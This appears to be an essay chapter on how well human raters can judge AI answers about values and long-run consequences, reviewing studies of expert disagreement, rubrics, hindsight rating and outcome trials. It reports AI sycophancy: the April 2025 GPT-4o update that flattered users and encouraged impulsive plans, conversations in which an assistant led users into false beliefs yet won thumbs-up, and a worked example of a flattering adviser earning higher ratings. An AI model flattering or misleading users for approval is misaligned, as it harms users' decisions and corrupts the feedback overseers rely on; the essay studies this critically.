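All these experiments used AI models much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so we can't use their error rates to judge how accurate raters are now. To find out, an organisation would need to test its raters on answers from its current model, using questions with known answers that the raters haven't seen. It would need to repeat the test regularly, because a good score from last year shows only that a rater could judge last year's model.

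## Rating AI answers about values and long-run consequences

Suppose someone asks an AI system whether to leave a secure job and start a business. The answer is hard to rate because good advice depends on what matters to the person, and because the results of following it may take years to appear. Solving either problem would still leave the other. For example, a rater who knew that the business would fail after three happy years would still have to decide whether the attempt was worthwhile.

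### What a rater could be right about

Kahneman and Klein wrote about judgments that events can prove right or wrong. To apply their conditions to a judgment of value, we first have to say what would make that judgment right. There are three main possibilities.

The simplest thing to ask raters for is their own preference. A rater asked which of two apologies they like better needs no expertise and can hardly be wrong. Skill matters only when raters judge on someone else's behalf. For example, they might predict which apology a customer will like, and the company can check that prediction by asking the customer.

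A second target is what a person would endorse on reflection. Someone may love a cutting reply to a sister at midnight and regret it by breakfast. Here feedback is possible, because a developer could ask again the next day or the next year. But developers seldom collect it. Most data on people's preferences record only what they liked at the time, according to Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*

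Sharma and colleagues used software to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude without reading them. They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their value judgments or lead them to act against their own values. Even the most common kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average.

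In about 50 cases, people sent messages that the AI had written to partners, relatives or former partners, and many later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". In about 50 others, people adopted false beliefs, including conspiracy theories, and most of them kept those beliefs. Regret is therefore selective feedback, because the people an AI misleads most thoroughly don't complain. Sharma and colleagues could also detect regret only when users expressed it in the same conversation. They acknowledge that the high approval might partly reflect a lasting wish to let someone else decide.

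The third possible target is a moral truth, such as whether it is wrong to break a promise to a dying relative. Even if such truths exist, there is no agreed outcome to check a rating against. Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* describes a study in which people rated AI answers to moral dilemmas as more trustworthy, reliable and nuanced than those of *New York Times* ethics columnist Kwame Anthony Appiah. Because no later event could show whether people were right to find an answer convincing, the ratings show only which answers convinced them.

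People can still assess the reasons for a moral view. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it was badly justified. A rater can notice a contradiction or a false premise without knowing the moral truth. But two raters who start from different principles may reach opposite conclusions without either making such errors.

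An instruction to pick the "better" answer doesn't define "better". One rater may choose the answer she likes, another the one he thinks the user will be grateful for in a year, and a third the one that seems morally right. They can disagree without any of them making a mistake.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Raters in mental health have professional training and strong reasons to take care. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 answers that four AI models gave to invented user messages. The messages covered problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and eating disorders, and varied in how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it.

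The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together going through the scales and discussing practice ratings. Each then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and the severity of potential harm, without knowing which model had written it.

The psychiatrists agreed poorly. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers. It was 0.27 over all factors, and anything below 0.40 is conventionally considered poor. Nearly three-quarters of the variation therefore came from differences between the psychiatrists and from inconsistency. Agreement was highest for active listening (0.295) and lowest for "boundaries" (0.087), meaning how clearly an answer stated the AI's limits. The psychiatrists differed most over answers about hallucinations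 and suicide and least over answers about ADHD.

In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a different approach. Expert A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone. Expert B cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help, and thought a safe but cold answer might make them close the chat. Expert C stressed that the same words could suit one culture and be wrong for another. Expert C also gave high marks for boundaries only if the answer explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional, while Expert A was satisfied if the answer did not pretend to be therapy and suggested professional help.

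Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement was principled and not a measurement error. In their view, further discussion would only have pushed someone to give up a defensible clinical philosophy, and averaging the scores produces a standard that none of the psychiatrists holds.

The scores for boundaries support them, because Expert C gave 2 out of 5 to 92% of the answers and Expert A's average was 1.7 points higher. But the researchers describe a deeper conflict than their figures establish. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce. For boundaries it was −0.20. A negative alpha can result from psychiatrists ranking the answers in opposite orders, but also from one being stricter than another. If one rater gave every answer 4 and another gave every answer 2, alpha would be close to −1, even though they never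 disagreed about which answer was better.

The researchers also point out that when Expert A gave 4 for boundaries, Expert C gave 2 in 96% of cases. Expert C gave 2 to 92% of all answers, so Expert C's score depended little on Expert A's. This matters for RLHF because a constant difference in strictness cancels out when raters compare two answers. The psychiatrists might have agreed more if they had chosen the better of two answers.

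The study also can't show how much of the disagreement came from principle and how much from inconsistent rating, because nobody rated the same answer twice. The interviews help, but people often describe their own judgments inaccurately. The researchers call the study an existence proof, since with only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, it shows that such disagreement can happen but not how common it is.

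Some of the disagreement was also about facts, such as whether a cold answer drives people away, or whether reminding them that they are talking to an AI makes them more likely to see a doctor. These questions depend on what users do next, which the psychiatrists never saw. As Expert A pointed out, an answer that reassures someone today might delay treatment for years. A trial could settle some of these questions, at least for users who are not in danger. But even if everyone accepted the results, they could still disagree about how many people it is acceptable for an AI to put off in order to protect one.

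### High agreement about news

Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, are much more optimistic about expert raters. They work with Forum AI, which builds evaluations of this kind, so they have an interest in the result. They cite Kahneman and Klein to support using experts, and suggest that medical diagnosis, intelligence analysis and "the evaluation of sensitive content" arguably meet the conditions for reliable intuition.

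One method starts with long interviews in which senior experts explain their judgments of particular AI answers. Staff turn the explanations into written standards, and other experts try to apply them. If those experts disagree, the staff look for ambiguities and revise the standards. An AI judge then learns to apply the final version.

In a test on AI answers about the news, two experts who had not helped to write the standards worked independently on new cases. Goldfarb and colleagues aimed for an alpha of at least 0.67:

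| What the experts judged | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Type of source, such as scholarly or commercial | 0.83 |
| Whether a state controls the source | 0.69 |
| Whether the answer is politically neutral | 0.72 |
| Which way a non-neutral answer leans | 0.65 |

The result for neutrality is impressive because people constantly argue about what is neutral. The experts reached this result by following a flowchart, first deciding what kind of question the user had asked and then applying the rules for that kind. For example, if a user asks for the case for a policy, an answer that argues only that side counts as neutral. If a question contains a false premise, the answer has to correct it.

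These figures are consistent with the psychiatrists' results. Jafari and colleagues kept their scales fixed and measured the disagreement, while Goldfarb and colleagues treated disagreement as a reason to rewrite the rules. Deciding whether a source is a newspaper or a think tank is also easier than judging the empathy of a reply to a suicidal person.

Agreement between raters also sets only an upper limit on their accuracy. If two raters disagree on 30 of 100 yes-or-no questions that have right answers, one of them must be wrong each time, so they make at least 15 mistakes each on average. If they agree on all 100, they could both be right every time or wrong every time. Two experts will agree that a one-sided essay is neutral if they both follow a flowchart that counts it as neutral when the user asked for one, but their agreement isn't evidence against the view that an AI should always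 mention the other side.

A researcher could test whether claims from highly rated outlets more often prove true, but there is no similar test for neutrality. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that expert consensus is not objective truth, that another panel might set different standards, and that their own standards are not the only or best definition of neutrality. They also admit that giving each answer a single label hides cases where reasonable experts differ. When a larger group of experts still can't agree, the majority decides.

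The appeal to Kahneman and Klein is therefore weak. The news study measured whether experts could apply a standard consistently, not whether they had learned from accurate feedback, and Shanteau listed intelligence analysts among the professions that perform poorly. Goldfarb and colleagues also cite Meehl's work on the inconsistency of unaided judgment, which is a better argument for written rules, although Meehl could check his formulas against real outcomes.

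The same problem affects their comparison of AI judges. A judge given the experts' standards agreed closely with the experts on which sources were bad, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two AI systems that wrote their own standards scored 0.30 and 0.03. The experts' labels were the answer key, so the first judge had the advantage of being given the standards behind those labels. The comparison shows that a general-purpose AI doesn't produce these experts' standards on its own, but it doesn't show that the standards identify more reliable sources.

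### Minutes to rate, years to find out

Long-run consequences are a different problem. There will be a right answer in five years, when the new business either exists or doesn't, but the rater has to score the advice now.

One response is to ask raters to think ahead. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 161 people who give advice for a living, such as teachers, counsellors and personal trainers. The participants read posts about self-discipline from an online forum, each with two replies from people and two from AI models, and ranked the replies from best to worst. They then ranked the replies again, imagining that the poster had followed the advice for several months.

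The raters preferred the AI replies on both questions, and by a wider margin when they thought about the long run. In a second experiment with 49 raters, an AI-edited version of a human reply came first overall, but an AI-edited version of an AI reply came first for long-term benefit.

Asking about the future clearly changes what raters consider, but it doesn't give them any information about the future. The researchers did not find out whether anyone who followed the advice became more disciplined. Most raters went through two posts and eight replies in about 21 minutes.

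Researchers can sometimes wait to see how advice turns out. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in Britain. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group chatted with it about hobbies. About 95% came back two to three weeks later. Three-quarters of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the AI's advice, but their well-being had improved no more than the control group's.

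The control group made this result possible. Someone who takes advice and feels better two weeks later might have felt better anyway, and can't repeat those weeks without the advice. A rater who heard what happened to individual users would have the same difficulty, and so would learn slowly even from honest reports of outcomes. Two or three weeks is also too short to judge advice about a marriage or a career, though it is long enough for advice about sleep.

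### Research ideas before and after the work

*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested how well experts' first ratings hold up. In an earlier study, language-processing researchers had scored ideas for new projects without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them, and had rated the AI's ideas higher.

Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI's ideas and 19 of the human ones, assigned at random within topics the researchers knew. Each spent about 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the central method. A new group of 58 expert reviewers scored the results, again without knowing where the ideas had come from. The scores run from 1 to 10:

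| | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI's ideas lost their lead on every measure and ended up scoring below the human ideas, though chance could explain the gaps when each idea counts once. Stricter reviewers in the second round can't explain the difference between the two groups, since the same reviewers scored both.

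The comments suggest that reviewers who saw only a proposal went wrong because they tended to assume the method would work. One called an idea hard to predict and based a favourable opinion on the experiments succeeding. They also almost entirely overlooked weaknesses such as high computing costs and missing comparisons with existing methods. In six projects, the AI had proposed an ambitious study with human judges, which the researchers had to replace with automatic scoring. Leaving out those six did not change the result.

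The average score for human ideas barely changed on three of the four measures, but Si and colleagues found only a weak correlation between most early and late scores. Reviewers can therefore pick the wrong projects even when their average score is accurate.

These reviewers were specialists, the ideas were in their own field, and the results took about three months. A reward model trained on their first scores would have learned to favour ideas whose advantage disappeared in practice. That is a good reason to distrust quick ratings of plans with more distant results. However, the study covered only techniques for prompting language models, and the AI that produced the ideas was much weaker than those of late 2026. The later scores were also still opinions, and nobody waited to see whether other researchers found the methods useful.

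### Rating after a simulated outcome

If waiting for the real outcome takes too long, a developer can simulate it. In the shopping experiment, Liang and colleagues found that people regretted fewer purchases when the chatbot was trained on ratings given after a simulated result. They explain that immediate ratings can reward a chatbot for giving people false hope.

A rater who scores advice immediately has to imagine how it will turn out, and the advice influences what the rater imagines. Suppose a new business has a 50% chance of surviving, and its owner values success at +10 and failure at −10. An honest adviser says 50%, so the owner expects an average of 0. A flatterer says 90%, so the owner expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 and rates the flatterer higher, even though the business's chances are the same.

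In hindsight rating, another AI model that hasn't seen the adviser's answer first simulates what happens after the person acts. Half the simulated businesses fail whichever adviser the owner listened to, so raising the owner's hopes doesn't improve the flatterer's ratings. If flattery also persuades people to start businesses they would otherwise have avoided, the flatterer's ratings fall.

Liang and colleagues also scored the purchases in their experiment objectively. A product that met the customer's requirement scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable product. Buying nothing scored 0, and an unsuitable product scored −1. People advised by the chatbot trained on immediate ratings averaged −0.16, which is worse than buying nothing. Those advised by the chatbot trained on hindsight ratings averaged 0.43. Simulations of restaurant recommendations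 and advice on choosing courses had similar results.

The researchers argue that the method works even if the simulation is inaccurate, because what the adviser tells the user can't influence the simulation. This removes the reward for deception but leaves the simulation's errors. If most new businesses succeeded in the simulation, the adviser would learn to recommend starting one, and the raters would see nothing wrong. It is easy to simulate whether a television has the right resolution, but Liang and colleagues accept that longer chains of cause and effect will need better methods. To simulate decisions about a career or a marriage, somebody would have to know how such decisions usually turn out, and the raters lacked that knowledge.

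### The update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users and encourage their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. The company began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback.

A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update came to be released. The update's training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. It did not say how much each change contributed.

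Before the release, the model did well in most of OpenAI's standard tests, none of which specifically measured flattery. Users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the good results with users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The thumbs-up ratings correctly recorded that users liked the answers. The mistake was to treat that approval as evidence that the answers were good for people.

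The testers had long experience with earlier models and perhaps felt uneasy because they noticed a departure from a familiar pattern, like the officer who ordered his crew out of the burning house. But people remember the testers' warning because it proved right. To know whether to trust such feelings, we would also need to know how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. OpenAI has since promised to give testers' impressions more weight. It could find out how much weight they deserve by recording each tester's warnings and confidence before every release.

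OpenAI also planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would detect flattery that people grow tired of, but not the kind Sharma and colleagues found, in which users adopted false beliefs and stayed grateful for them.

### Is the raters' environment wicked?

Rating AI answers for their long-run consequences is mostly a wicked learning environment. Raters learn from immediate reactions and from labels that other people wrote, then use what they learned to judge results that will appear years later. The GPT-4o update showed that immediate reactions can mislead. Hogarth's definition of a wicked environment covers both missing and misleading feedback.

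But raters may also have learned from experience outside the rating work. A careers adviser who has kept in touch with clients for ten years may have learned something true about who regrets leaving a secure job. An organisation that wants raters with foresight should ask where they could have acquired it. A job title is not enough evidence, and neither is a good record on short-range predictions, which did not guarantee long-range accuracy among political forecasters.

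Whether raters judge answers about values in a kind or wicked environment depends on what they are asked to judge. If they report a personal preference, they have nothing to predict, so the environment is neither. But if they judge what users will endorse on reflection, they are making a forecast and usually don't learn the result. That environment is wicked, and a developer could improve it by asking users later.

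People can reasonably argue that the concept of kind and wicked learning environments does not apply to moral truth. Kahneman and Klein's conditions concern cues that predict outcomes, and nobody agrees on what the outcome of a moral judgment would be. The difficulty resembles Rittel and Webber's planning problems more than the typhoid doctor's mistake, which a controlled test could have exposed. Someone who believes in moral truths may reply that raters can be wrong about them and never find out, which would be the most extreme case of missing feedback.

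The two sides disagree about ethics, but on either view, rating 10,000 moral dilemmas gives nobody a track record of being right, and feeling certain is no evidence of being right. Moral ratings can still differ in quality. An organisation can check whether raters have their facts right, and whether they give the same verdict when the people in a dilemma swap places and nothing else changes.

### Splitting the question and writing rubrics

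A more practical approach is for developers to have the claims in an answer checked separately instead of asking for one overall judgment. For advice about the new business, a rater can look up whether the answer describes the tax rules correctly. If the answer gives the business a 60% chance of lasting a year, the developer can calculate a Brier score for that forecast once the year is over, and ask the user then whether the advice still seems good.

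Splitting the question doesn't settle how much each part should count. Nobody can look up how much security a person should give up for independence, or what the right weights were in the dispute over police bullets in Denver. An answer can also pass every separate check and still fail as a whole, for example by hiding the one serious risk among ten trivial ones.

A rubric, or written list of what a good answer must contain, makes raters more consistent and shows others what those raters reward. In the trial of personal advice, Luettgau and colleagues had clinicians, careers coaches and relationship counsellors write rubrics for harmful advice and grade examples. They trained a small AI model on the grades, and it separated safe from harmful examples with 96% accuracy. The model screened every message in the trial, and a manual review of those it flagged found that 0.09% of all messages were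 potentially harmful.

The advice was almost always safe by professional standards, but it brought no lasting gain in well-being. The rubric measured safety as intended, but it didn't measure whether the advice helped people. The researchers learned that only when they contacted people again.

Someone also has to choose a rubric's rules. A rule such as "the answer must state that it comes from an AI" would have removed much of the psychiatrists' disagreement about boundaries, but only by adopting Expert C's view. Jafari and colleagues would prefer experts to declare their approach before they start rating, so that developers can keep ratings from different approaches separate instead of averaging them.

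This keeps information that an average loses, but the developer still has to decide which ratings to use. A crisis line can choose experts whose approach suits callers in danger. The developer of a general chatbot doesn't know whether the next user is in danger or curious about ways to cope with stress. The chatbot may drive away someone who needed to talk if the standard is strict, or fail to send someone to a doctor if it is relaxed. Raters' scores can't determine which mistake is worse.
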